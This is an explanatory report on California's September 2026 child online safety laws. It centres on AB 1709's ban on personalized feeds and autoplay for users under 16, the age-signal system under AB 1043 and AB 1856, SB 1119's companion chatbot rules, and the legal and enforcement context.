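# California's 13 child online safety laws of September 2026

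## What was signed, and what California law already required

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills meant to protect children from harm by social media, artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots and related technology. AB 1709 bars certain online platforms from giving users under 16 "addictive features", chiefly personalized feeds and autoplay. SB 1119 sets safety duties and default time limits for children's use of companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold continuing, human-like conversations and meet a user's social needs. AB 2 makes large social media companies pay damages when their carelessness injures a child, and SB 867 puts a four-year moratorium on children's toys that contain a companion chatbot. The remaining bills deal with age checks, children's data, technology in schools and sexual images of minors.

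Newsom announced the laws at the Bay Area Discovery Museum in Sausalito. Maria Raine stood at the press conference with a photograph of her son Adam, who died by suicide in 2025, aged 16, after interacting with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. SB 1119 is named "Adam's Law" after him. Newsom said parents "can't compete" with the engineering and the algorithms (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). The legislature had finished work on the bills days earlier, soon after Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to settle a suit by state attorneys general over harm to teenagers.

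### The bills in the package

The table lists the bills by subject. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) summarizes the governor's office's announcement and gives several bills' subjects but not their numbers. Those bills are at the foot of the table. The table has ten rows for 13 bills, so some subjects may cover more than one bill, and the summary may also omit some subjects.

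| Bill and known authors | Subject | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1709 (Josh Lowenthal) | Social media design | Covered platforms may not provide addictive feeds, autoplay or other addictive features to users under 16 |
| AB 2 (Josh Lowenthal) | Liability of social media companies | Platforms with more than $100 million in annual gross revenue owe statutory damages if they fail to exercise ordinary care and injure a child |
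| SB 1119 (Steve Padilla, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and others) | Companion chatbots | Operators must assess risks to children, follow crisis protocols, offer parental controls, undergo independent audits and limit children's use by default |
| SB 867 (Steve Padilla) | Toys | Four-year moratorium on toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 |
| AB 1856 | Age signals | Expands and revises existing age-checking duties |
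| AB 2246 | Children's data | Businesses whose products children are likely to use may not demand a child's data as a condition of service |
| Number not given | Child sexual abuse material | Wider duties for companies to act on such material; the package also addresses altered and AI-generated images |
| Number not given | School-issued devices | Listed by subject only |
| Number not given | Student data | Listed by subject only |
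| Number not given | Digital wellness | Listed by subject only |

Reports differ on which laws belong on the list. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California government, includes an age-checking law among the measures Newsom signed with the package. Xinhua's list of subjects also includes age assurance, meaning any way of establishing a user's age. Both descriptions could refer to AB 1856.

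AB 2246, the children's design law for products "likely to be accessed by children", is most likely one of the 13, though this is less certain. Xinhua's list includes children's privacy, and the Kids Code Coalition, which campaigns for such rules, issued its statement welcoming the law on 10 September itself. However, CalMatters mentions AB 2246 directly after two bills on auditors of AI tools that Newsom had signed earlier in the week, so a reader could think all three were signed then. The two auditor bills are not among the 13, although SB 1119 also includes independent audits.

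Some summaries confuse the separate laws. MLex's *California governor signs state's Age-Appropriate Design Code into law* (2026) attributes the ban on addictive features for under-16s to the design code, which covers children's data and default settings. The ban is in AB 1709. That bill prohibits platforms from providing certain features to users under 16, but it doesn't prohibit teenagers from using social media, so headlines about banning them overstate it. A company can comply by switching the features off for those users. Because it can also comply by keeping them out, critics regard the bill as a ban in practice.

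### Earlier California laws

California had been legislating on the subject for four years. Dinzeo (2026), in *California passes slate of bills advancing child online-safety push*, describes the new bills as the work of lawmakers who had learned from years of litigation over the older ones. Five earlier laws matter most:

- The Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (AB 2273, 2022) told online services to consider the best interests of child users and to set privacy and safety protections by default; the California Governor's Office (2024) was still reporting a court fight over it two years later.
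- SB 976 (2024), the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, barred platforms from knowingly giving minors an addictive feed, or sending them notifications at night and in school hours, without a parent's consent.
- SB 243 (2025) was the state's first law on companion chatbots and required disclosure that the companion is an AI, a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors.
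- AB 1043 (2025), the Digital Age Assurance Act, required operating systems and app stores to send apps an age signal, a message stating which age bracket the user is in.
- AB 56 (2025) required social media platforms to show users under 18 a health warning, which Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* (2025) likens to the one on tobacco.

The Orion's *Governor Newsom signs Phone-Free School Act, other technology-focused bills* mentions parental consent only for feeds, but under SB 976 consent also lifts the limit on notifications.

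Much of the 2026 package amends or tightens these laws. AB 1709 removes the parental-consent option for users under 16, so a parent can no longer approve a personalized feed for a 14-year-old. AB 1856 revises the age-checking duties that AB 1043 created. SB 1119 goes well beyond SB 243. Common Sense Media and other child safety groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it, according to Tech Policy Press' *What tech bills California Governor Newsom signed or vetoed in 2025*. They backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed.

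### How a bill becomes law and takes effect

AB bills start in the State Assembly, and SB bills start in the State Senate. Each house numbers its bills in order of introduction and restarts the count every two-year session. AB 56 and AB 1043, both from 2025, therefore belong to the same series as AB 1709. AB 2 has a low number because Lowenthal introduced it in December 2024, at the start of the session.

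Committees in the first house examine and amend the bill, and the full house votes on it. The second house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor. An ordinary bill needs a majority of all members in each house, which is 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. Bills often change a good deal before they pass, so an early summary may not describe the final law accurately.

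The governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2025, Newsom signed 794 bills and vetoed 123, according to CALÓ News. The 2026 session ended on 31 August, and California Courts Newsroom's *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026) gives 30 September as the governor's deadline. Newsom signed the 13 bills almost three weeks before that deadline.

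Under the state constitution, most bills take effect on 1 January of the year after they are signed, which for these bills means 1 January 2027. The two common exceptions are urgency bills, which need a two-thirds vote and take effect immediately, and bills that set a later date for their duties to begin, so that companies or regulators have time to prepare. For example, Newsom signed AB 1043 in October 2025, but its duties for operating systems and app stores start only in 2027. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor's administration will oversee most of the package's implementation.

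### The Attorney General, penalties and damages

California's Attorney General, currently Rob Bonta, is the state's chief law officer and runs the California Department of Justice. Voters elect the Attorney General separately from the governor. The Attorney General has three roles that matter for these laws.

The Attorney General's office can sue companies that break a state law, for money or for a court order to stop. It can also write regulations where a statute gives it that power. AB 1709 gives it that power and creates an e-Safety Advisory Commission inside the Department of Justice, according to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, *California legislation end of session check in*. Regulations have the force of law, but the office must first publish a draft, take public comments and submit the result to a separate state agency for review. The Attorney General also defends state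 laws in court, so lawsuits against them usually name Bonta as the defendant.

A company that breaks one of these laws can owe money in two ways. The first is a civil penalty, a fine that a public prosecutor wins for the state. The prosecutor has to prove the violation but normally doesn't have to show that it hurt anyone in particular. Under AB 1043, as passed in 2025, only the Attorney General can sue, for civil penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child if the violation was negligent and up to $7,500 per affected child if it was intentional.

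Damages go to the injured person, who normally has to prove both the injury and its cause. The amount is often the hardest thing to prove, because harms such as an eating disorder or a year of lost sleep are difficult to value in money. Statutory damages ease that problem by setting a sum in the law. Under AB 2, a child can recover $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million, or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater. The child must still show that the company failed to use ordinary care, meaning the care a reasonable company would have taken, and that this failure caused the injury.

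Who can enforce a law affects how much enforcement it gets. A law that only the Attorney General can enforce depends on the staff and priorities of one office. When families can sue, many lawyers have a reason to bring cases, and companies face a risk that is harder to predict. Companies therefore tend to fight a private right to sue harder than they fight a penalty of similar size.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

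Two bodies of federal law limit how California can regulate online services. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else supplied. If a user posts a defamatory video, the victim can sue the user but generally not the site. Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith. It overrides inconsistent state law, but it does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018.

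Section 230 does not protect a company's own content or, in many courts' view, its own product design. Plaintiffs have therefore turned to suing over features instead of posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour. The parents' claim did not depend on anything another user had posted. Feeds are a harder case because a feed is both a design choice and a way of presenting other people's posts. Section 230 is a poor fit for chatbots, since the company's own system writes the replies.

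The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government, including the states, to abridge the freedom of speech. It applies to outright bans and to laws that let private people sue over speech, and it protects minors as well as adults. When someone challenges a law, a court asks whether the law restricts speech or only conduct. If it restricts speech, the court asks whether the restriction depends on the speech's content. If it does, the law faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the state needs an important interest and may not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

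California has lost under the stricter test before. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The justices found no adequate proof that the games caused harm and refused to recognize a new category of speech that states could keep from children. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check their visitors' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny because states may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, and the burden on adults was incidental. Most of what teenagers see on social media is not obscene for minors, so the Texas ruling helps California only in part.

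In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it arranges posts according to its own standards of what is worth showing. The majority expressly left open whether the same is true of personalized feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. If these feeds are not protected expression, a state has much more room to regulate them.

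Opponents usually sue before any company is fined, and ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the state from enforcing a law while the case is pending. To get one, they must show, among other things, that they are likely to win and that they would otherwise suffer harm that money could not later repair. Courts readily accept that a loss of free speech is such harm, so these early rulings depend mostly on the strength of the constitutional argument.

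## The ban on personalized feeds and autoplay for under-16s (AB 1709)

AB 1709 bars covered platforms from providing addictive features to users under 16. It adds a chapter to the Business and Professions Code that sets out platforms' duties, and a chapter to the Government Code that creates an advisory commission. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Common Sense Media, which backed it. The bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces the signed text in *AB 1709* (2026), but the summary above the text describes an earlier version, which would have barred anyone under 16 from holding an account on a covered platform.

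### What counts as an addictive feature

The law lists three addictive features: an addictive feed, autoplay, and any other feature that the Attorney General adds by regulation. It describes all three as psychologically exploitative features that are intended to maximize engagement and that foreseeably lead to compulsive use. It is unclear whether a prosecutor must prove those qualities for a particular feed. The more natural reading is that feeds and autoplay count without such proof, and that the description limits only what the Attorney General may add. A company could still argue that its feed has some other purpose and falls outside the definition. The law does not define autoplay.

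The definition of an addictive feed copies SB 976, the 2024 law on children's feeds, almost word for word. A feed is addictive if it shows multiple pieces of media that users made or shared, and the service recommends, selects or prioritizes them using information about the user or the user's device. The service need only use this information "in part", so a single personal signal among many can bring a feed within the definition.

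The definition of a personalized feed excludes two common ways of presenting media. A page of the day's most-shared posts that looks the same to everyone is excluded because it uses no information about the viewer. A streaming service's catalogue of studio films is excluded because users neither made nor shared the films.

### The seven exceptions

A feed that does use information about the user is still lawful if it meets one of seven conditions, or several in combination:

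1. The service does not keep the information tied to the user or device, and the information does not concern the user's earlier interactions with other people's media. An app could probably use a phone's current location to show nearby posts, as long as it did not store the location against the account.
2. The information consists of search terms that the service does not keep tied to the user or device.
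3. The information consists of privacy or accessibility settings that the user chose, technical details of the device, or signals about whether the user is a minor.
4. The user expressly and unambiguously asked for specific media or for media by a particular author, creator or poster, or asked the service to block that media or change its priority. The service may not use other information about the user to choose or rank the items, unless another exception allows it, and audio and video may not play automatically.
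5. The media consists of direct, private communications between users.
6. The item is simply the next one in an existing sequence from the same author, creator, poster or source, and does not play automatically.
7. The service has to select or rank the media in order to comply with AB 1709 or regulations under it.

Over the summer, the legislature narrowed the last exception on this list, which in June had covered anything necessary to comply with state or federal law. It also restored SB 976's wording that allows services to combine exceptions, so a platform can show posts from accounts a teenager chose and also apply her accessibility settings to them.

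The exception for signals about minors partly addresses an objection from Meta. ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) quotes Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan as saying that the company uses personalization to deliver age-appropriate content to teenagers. Under AB 1709, Meta may still use the fact that a user is a minor to filter posts, but it may not fill her feed with posts selected based on her viewing history, even if they are age-appropriate.

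### A 15-year-old's app under the law

For example, a 15-year-old Californian might use an app that lets her follow accounts, like posts, search, watch videos and send messages. The app is a covered platform, and its operator has chosen to let her keep an account.

| Item in the app | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts she follows, newest first | Yes | She asked for those people's posts, and the order depends on nothing else about her; videos must wait until she presses play |
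| The same posts, ranked by what she is likely to open | No | The ranking uses her past behavior |
| Posts recommended because of her likes | No | Likes are earlier interactions with other people's media |
| The most popular posts, the same for all users | Yes | The app uses no information about her |
| Results for a search she has just typed | Yes | The app may use search terms if it does not keep them tied to her or rank the results by her history |
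| Posts that appear next week because of that search | No | The app has kept the search term and tied it to her |
| The next video in a creator's series | Yes, if she starts it | It continues an existing sequence from the same creator |
| Another creator's video that starts by itself | No | This is autoplay, however the app chose the video |
| Private messages from a friend | Yes | The law exempts direct, private communications |

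The answer in the first row depends on counting a "follow" as an express request. AB 1709 does not mention following, but a person who presses a button to receive someone's posts has asked for that poster's media about as clearly as an app allows.

The exception for requests covers specific items and particular creators but does not mention topics. If the girl tells the app that she likes football and it fills her feed with football posts from strangers, no exception clearly applies, though she could search for football each time. Forums raise a similar problem. She can open one forum and read what every other visitor sees, but a home page that combines the forums she has joined relies on information about her, and a forum is not obviously an "author, creator, or poster". The Attorney General could clarify both points by regulation.

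### Infinite scroll

The signed text defines only addictive feeds and autoplay as addictive features, though the Attorney General may add others later. It does not ban infinite scroll, the design in which a page keeps loading new posts as the user moves down, although several news reports say it does. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) listed "endless scrolling" among the banned features, and CalMatters listed infinite scroll.

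The version of AB 1709 that the Assembly passed in May listed notifications and endless scrolls as addictive features. Amendments set out in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 30 June, removed both. Both still appear in the law's opening findings, where the legislature explains why it acted, but findings impose no duties.

The ban will change less for most teenagers than it might seem. Users under 16 will lose endless streams of recommendations because the law prohibits the recommendations, but platforms can still show them an endless stream of posts from accounts they follow, newest first, unless the Attorney General decides otherwise.

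### Which services the law covers

A covered platform is any website, online service or app, including but not limited to social media, that offers an addictive feature as a significant part of its service. California law defines a social media platform as a service that connects users socially and lets them set up a profile, keep a list of connections and post content for others to see. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, responding to doubts about YouTube, said it qualifies. AB 1709 does not define "significant part" and, unlike AB 2, has no revenue threshold, so small services must comply too.

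AB 1709 exempts two kinds of services. The first is services whose users interact only through commercial transactions or consumer reviews, such as online marketplaces. A marketplace that let its users chat or post videos for one another would lose the exemption. The second is services that run a feed mainly for cloud storage, such as photo backup apps.

The definition is wider than the one the Senate Judiciary Committee described in June, which would have covered only social media platforms and any other services the Attorney General specified. The signed text went back to covering websites and apps in general. It also depends on whether a service offers an addictive *feature*, whereas the May version referred to an addictive *feed*. Autoplay alone is an addictive feature, and no clause limits it to user-made videos. A television streaming service that automatically starts the next episode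 could therefore be a covered platform, even though its catalogue is not an addictive feed. A court might well reject that reading, because the law's findings are all about social media.

It is also unclear whether the law covers people who browse without an account. The law protects a "user", meaning a California resident who "accesses or seeks to create an account on a covered platform". A child who watches videos without logging in is protected if "accesses" refers to the platform, but not if it refers to the account. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research nonprofit, warned about this gap while the bill was still an account ban. EPIC's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), a letter of 18 June to a Senate committee, pointed out that companies can track a device and serve it a personalized feed without an account.

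### Stripped-down accounts or deletion

The law expressly permits a platform to let users under 16 have accounts without any addictive feature. Otherwise, the platform must delete their accounts and any personal information associated with them. In either case, it must take reasonable measures to ensure that users under 16 do not receive an addictive feature.

Adults are also subject to age checks, because a covered platform must verify a user's age, normally through a signal from the device, before it provides an addictive feature such as a personalized feed. Earlier versions of the bill barred platforms from using age-check data for advertising, profiling or recommendations. The signed law has no such clause, although SB 976 contains a similar limit for data that companies collect under its own rules.

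### What the Attorney General can change

The Attorney General can add to the list of addictive features. The law sets no separate test for additions, but presumably they must fit its general description of features that exploit users psychologically and foreseeably lead to compulsive use. Obvious candidates include infinite scroll, night-time notifications and "streaks", which reward users for opening an app every day.

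The Attorney General can also change the definition of a covered platform when necessary to include services that make addictive features available to users under 16. This wording suggests expansion, but the bill's early supporters expected the power to allow exclusions too. *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), an April staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a power to add services that pose equivalent risks and exclude services that do not offer addictive features to this age group. Both powers are optional, and the ban on addictive feeds and autoplay applies even if the Attorney General never writes a regulation.

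### Penalties

Only the Attorney General or a local public prosecutor, such as a district attorney, can sue under AB 1709. A family cannot use it to claim damages. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and $50,000 per affected minor for a knowing one. For a platform that wrongly gave 10,000 minors a personalized feed, the maximum would be:

- negligent violation: 10,000 × $25,000 = $250 million
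- knowing violation: 10,000 × $50,000 = $500 million

Under AB 1043, the 2025 law on age signals, the maximum penalty for the same number of children would be $25 million for negligent violations and $75 million for intentional ones.

The court can impose much less than the maximum. It must consider the size of the platform, the severity and duration of the violation, and the platform's good-faith efforts to comply. The maximum depends on the number of minors, not the number of days, so for the same number of minors it is the same whether a platform left autoplay on for a weekend or a year. Only the court's assessment of duration can make the penalties differ. The law provides no penalty for a violation that is neither negligent nor knowing, such as when a child defeats a careful age check.

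### The e-Safety Advisory Commission

AB 1709 creates an e-Safety Advisory Commission with seven members (Common Sense Media's summary gives the number as five). The governor appoints four, and the leader of the Senate, the speaker of the Assembly and the Attorney General appoint one each. Members serve without pay for at most eight consecutive years, and whoever appointed them can remove them at any time. The governor who takes office in January 2027 will therefore be able to replace a majority of the commission, even if Newsom fills those seats first.

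The commission's members must have expertise in relevant fields, such as pediatrics, child psychology, platform design, education and advocacy for marginalized young people. At least one member must have experience with LGBTQ+ civil rights or with state policy on LGBTQ+ youth. That requirement reflects an objection to the original bill from groups such as the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people. They had argued that an account ban would cut some teenagers off from their main source of support. The commission may also advise on safe access to online communities for isolated LGBTQ+ youth.

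Its other subjects include the accuracy and privacy of age checks, harmful design features, the effects of age limits on different groups, and the Attorney General's regulations under AB 1709. It must report on its activities to the legislature and the governor by 1 January each year and recommend changes in the law. Because the law itself takes effect on 1 January 2027, a substantive first report is unlikely before 2028.

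The idea for the commission came from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator with powers of its own, and from AB 1700, a separate bill by Assemblymember Lowenthal that did not move forward. *Lowenthal Introduces Assembly Bill 1709 to Ensure Stronger Protections for Children Online*, an undated page from Lowenthal's office, described a body that would help implement and enforce internet safety law. California's final version is far weaker than the Australian regulator, since the signed text makes the commission "purely advisory" and places it in the Department of Justice for administrative purposes only. An earlier version would have required the commission to report how many platforms were complying and what enforcement had taken place. The final law does not require that, and the Attorney General no longer has to consult the commission before writing regulations.

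### How SB 976 differs

AB 1709 leaves SB 976 in force, and platforms must follow both from 2027. SB 976 covers everyone under 18 but allows an addictive feed with a parent's verified consent. Its original rule applied only when the service actually knew the user was a minor. From 1 January 2027, a service must instead have reasonably determined that a user is *not* a minor before providing the feed without that consent. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs California bill to limit ‘addictive’ social media feeds for kids* (2024) says SB 976 takes effect in 2027, but that is when the stricter rule on age begins.

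SB 976 also has rules that AB 1709 lacks. Without parental consent, services may not send minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays from September through May. Children's accounts must be private by default (Fortune, 2024). Services must also hide like counts by default, offer parental controls and publish their number of minor users. Courts have blocked the rules on notifications, like counts and publishing user numbers while a lawsuit continues, but the limit on feeds remains in effect.

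In combination, the two laws treat users as follows:

| Age | Personalized feed | Autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | Not allowed, even with a parent's consent | Not allowed |
| 16 or 17 | Allowed only with a parent's consent | Not banned in itself |
| 18 or over | Allowed after an age check | Allowed after an age check |

Autoplay still has a limited effect on the rules for 16- and 17-year-olds. Under SB 976, as under AB 1709, a feed of accounts the user requested loses its exception if the videos play automatically. A service would then need a parent's consent to show that feed to a 16- or 17-year-old.

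EPIC argued in its June letter that SB 976's consent rule makes parents enforce the state's policy and removes the protection entirely for children whose parents agree. AB 1709 solves that problem only for users under 16. Supporters of parental consent can respond that families differ and that a parent may have good reasons to let a 15-year-old use a personalized feed, which parents will no longer be able to permit from 2027.

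### From an account ban to a feature ban

Lowenthal introduced AB 1709 in February 2026, two months after Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect. The April version followed the Australian model by prohibiting covered platforms from letting anyone under 16 create or maintain an account and requiring them to delete existing accounts held by under-16s. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 1709 Lowenthal* (2026) describes the issue as whether platforms with addictive feeds should allow children under 16 to have accounts at all. Even under that version, children could still have watched public videos without logging in. The Assembly passed the bill by 76 votes to 0 on 28 May.

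The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff thought that, under the April version of the bill, a platform could escape the ban by offering youth accounts without an addictive feed. EPIC disagreed, because the definition covered any platform that provided such a feed to "users", including adults. On that reading, Instagram would have had to expel teenagers even if it removed every personalized feed for them. EPIC's reading fits the wording of that version better, because no clause made an exception for youth accounts.

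In its June letter, EPIC asked the Senate to ban the features instead of the accounts. It predicted that courts would strike down an account ban for restricting more speech than necessary. It also expected many children to get round a ban and use the adult version without protection. Lowenthal agreed to amendments, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved 13–0 on 30 June. The new text appeared on 9 July. According to LegiScan's *CA AB1709* (2026), the Senate amended the bill twice more in August and passed it 39–0 on 31 August. The Assembly accepted the changes 78–0 the same day.

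EPIC wanted addictive features turned off for every user until the user requested them and proved that they were not a minor. It also wanted a ban on pestering people to turn the features on, and an end to parental consent in SB 976. The legislature adopted only part of the last proposal, so platforms can no longer rely on parental consent for users under 16.

### Is it still a ban on social media?

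The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026), published on 31 July, that the amendments changed little. It repeated this view in *A.B. 1709* (2026), a letter asking Newsom for a veto. EFF says the definition of an addictive feed covers virtually every system that platforms use to recommend posts. Since nearly all large services depend on such systems, it concludes that users under 16 lose access to social media as it now exists. EPIC (2026) takes the opposite view of the same text and congratulated the legislature on regulating design "instead of banning" minors' access.

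EPIC is right about what the law prohibits. The text expressly allows a platform to give a 15-year-old an account, and EFF acknowledges in its letter that access remains possible if the platform removes the prohibited features. Some headlines go further than EFF does. For example, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) appears to include 16- and 17-year-olds, whom AB 1709 does not cover.

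EFF is also largely right about how much the definition covers. Platforms cannot base recommendations on likes, viewing history or, probably, stated interests. But EFF (2026) overstates the ban on one important point by including "who a user follows" among the information that platforms could no longer use. The exception for requested creators allows platforms to use that information, provided that they do not add other personal information to rank the posts and that videos do not autoplay. A teenager can therefore keep a feed of friends, musicians and news outlets. However, the app can no longer help her discover people she does not already know about, and young people who post lose some ways of reaching strangers their own age.

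EFF also objects that AB 1709 directly conflicts with SB 976 and AB 1043, though its letter does not identify the clauses. On feeds, at least, a company would not have to break one law to obey another. SB 976 permits a personalized feed for a 15-year-old with a parent's consent but does not require one, so a company that refuses to provide it complies with both SB 976 and AB 1709.

The text retains traces of the original plan. The chapter's title is still "Covered Platform Age Restriction", and one finding still supports a "minimum age requirement for social media use". EPIC had proposed replacing that finding with one about addictive features, but the legislature kept the original. The wording could matter in court, since EPIC had warned that judges are likely to treat a law that looks like a ban as a ban.

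The option to delete accounts is more important. EPIC wrote in its June letter that companies in Florida were responding to that state's law by removing young users and keeping the addictive features. AB 1709 lets companies do the same in California. Whether they do will depend largely on what each service still offers without recommendations. Meta agreed to make similar changes in its settlement with the states, according to KALW, so it may have to build a restricted version for teenagers anyway. A short-video app whose main screen shows recommended clips from strangers has more reason to close a 15-year-old's account, because it has less to offer her without those clips.

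## How a service is to learn a user's age

AB 1709 treats a 15-year-old differently from a 16-year-old, so a platform has to find out its users' ages. The main source will be the age signal that devices send to apps under the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1856 amends that act before then.

The signal depends on the birth date or age that an adult enters while setting up a device, and nobody has to check whether the entry is true.

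### From device setup to app

GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the signed text of the amended act. The system has five steps:

1. During account setup on a phone, computer or similar device, the operating system asks the "account holder" for the birth date or age of the device's primary user. The account holder must be an adult or the user's parent or guardian.
2. The operating system converts the answer into a bracket. The act sets four as a minimum: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.
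3. The app store requests this signal from the operating system and passes it on to any developer who asks for it.
4. The developer requests the signal, from the store or the operating system, when someone downloads the app and launches it.
5. The developer treats the signal as the main evidence of the user's age and uses it to comply with other laws.

The act requires companies only to ask for a user's age, and it does not make a download wait for the answer, although The Record's report on the 2025 signing, *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*, describes a requirement to check users' ages before they can download apps. The act also does not restrict what young people can see, contrary to EFF (2026), which describes it as requiring operating systems and app stores to block young people from lawful speech. Any restriction comes from other laws, such as AB 1709, that the developer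 must then obey.

The act deems a developer that receives a signal to have "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. Many child-safety rules apply only when a company knows that a user is a child, which gives companies a reason not to ask. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of age limits on chatbots, points out that chatbot companies' own bans on child users have the same weakness.

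However, if a developer has "clear and convincing" internal information that the user's age is different, it must rely on that information instead.

The Attorney General can seek the civil penalties described earlier from companies that violate the act. But an operating system provider or app store that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable for a wrong signal or for what a developer does with it. Developers have matching protection. A parent or child who enters a false age does not violate the act, because its duties fall on companies.

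Operating system providers have longer, until 1 July 2027, to offer a way to enter an age on devices set up before 2027. Setup on a new device must require an answer, but the screen for older devices need only allow one. Devices whose owners ignore the screen may never send a signal, and most devices in use may send none in the first half of 2027.

### What AB 1856 changed

AB 1856 does not extend age signals to browsers and websites, although several summaries say it does. The Assembly gave the bill final approval, 69 to 0, on 27 August, and Newsom signed it on 10 September as Chapter 184 of the 2026 statutes.

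The extension was in the version that the Assembly first passed in May. Later versions dropped it, according to the bill's record at CalMatters, but Ungovr's *California* (2026), an overview of state age-check laws last reviewed in July, still includes it. GovBuddy's summary above the signed text is also out of date. It says that the bill widens the definition of an app to include online services and that a developer's knowledge of a user's age no longer carries over to its other platforms, but the signed text makes neither change.

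Accounts also differ on how far the extension would have gone. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), a staff analysis of the April version, describes a parallel system for browsers and for websites that other laws already require to verify ages. In late May, EFF warned in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) that all browsers and websites would have to request and collect users' ages.

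The signed law makes these changes:

- It deletes a definition under which "user" meant only a child. The signal now plainly covers adults as well.
- It limits the setup duty to operating systems that run on a device and have an account setup feature.
- It requires app stores to request the signal and relay it.
- It forbids companies covered by the act to prompt users to change their age information.
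- It forbids anyone to request a signal unless this act or another law requires it.
- It deems a developer to know the age shown by clear and convincing internal information, such as an age that a parent gave for a child's profile.
- It excludes distributors of open-source software from the definition of an operating system provider.

### When there is no signal

A platform that cannot learn a user's age from a signal must follow the stricter age rule in SB 976. From 2027, that rule requires a service to have "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor.

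The California Department of Justice's proposed *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act Regulations* would set rules on what counts as a reasonable way to learn a user's age. A service could choose among several methods, including facial analysis, the user's behavior on the service, identity documents, and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether someone is a minor. The service would have to publish a report on how its method works and how accurate it is, guard against cheating, and let users appeal. It could not require an identity document or make one the only option.

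The proposed rules also bar a service from relying on a user's own declaration of being an adult. Yet they treat an age signal as actual knowledge, so a service that receives an "18 or over" signal need not check further. An app therefore can't rely on a false birth date that a 14-year-old types into it, but if he types the same date into his phone at setup, every app can treat him as an adult. This difference makes sense only if an adult sets up the device. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* justifies reliance on the signal as a way to reduce the burden on services. It adds that a service may not rely on an adult signal if it has clear and convincing information that the user is under 18.

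The fallback also uses the wrong age cutoff for AB 1709. A platform must determine whether a user is under 18 for SB 976, but under 16 for AB 1709. If a facial scan suggests that a user is a minor, the platform still can't tell whether the user is 15 or 17, and a 17-year-old may have a personalized feed with a parent's consent. The platform could ask the parent for the child's age when it seeks consent, or refuse the feed to every minor.

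SB 976 requires the Attorney General to adopt the rules by 1 January 2027, but they may not be ready in time. In late November, staff were still reviewing public comments, according to the department's page on SB 976 (2026). A separate state agency then has 30 working days for its own review. The duty to make a reasonable determination starts on 1 January even if the rules are not ready, so services may have to choose a method without knowing whether the state will accept it.

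### The choice for chatbot operators

SB 1119, the companion chatbot law, lets operators either determine each user's age or give every user the law's protections for children. An operator that determines age tries the signal first, then the SB 976 method if the signal fails.

*A Victory for Children*, an announcement on Senator Steve Padilla's site by the legislators who wrote SB 1119, lists "mandatory age assurance" among the bill's requirements. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) allows an alternative, so age assurance is not mandatory.

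Under the second option, adults would by default face the same limits as children, including one hour per session and two hours a day. The operator could lift those limits only once it had actual knowledge that the user was not a child. A general-purpose service with many adult customers would probably rather learn their ages. The second option suits a small operator, or one whose chatbot people use only briefly. An operator that bans children altogether must still pick one of the two options and describe its age assurance publicly.

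The choice itself applies from 1 January 2027, but most of the protections for children begin on 1 July.

### Three cases

For example, a mother buys a phone in early 2027 and enters her 14-year-old daughter's birth date. When the girl installs a video app, its developer receives her age bracket, "13 to 15", but not her birth date. The developer must give her a version without addictive features or close her account. From July, a chatbot on the same phone must apply the limits for children.

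The developer must also treat her as under 16 when she logs in to its website through the phone's browser. The law is less clear about logins from a school laptop. One clause covers any website where she can create an account for the same service, but another mentions only logins from the phone.

If the operating system has the girl's birth date, it can move her into the next bracket when she turns 16. The act also lets her mother enter only an age, but it doesn't specify how the system should update the bracket without a birth date.

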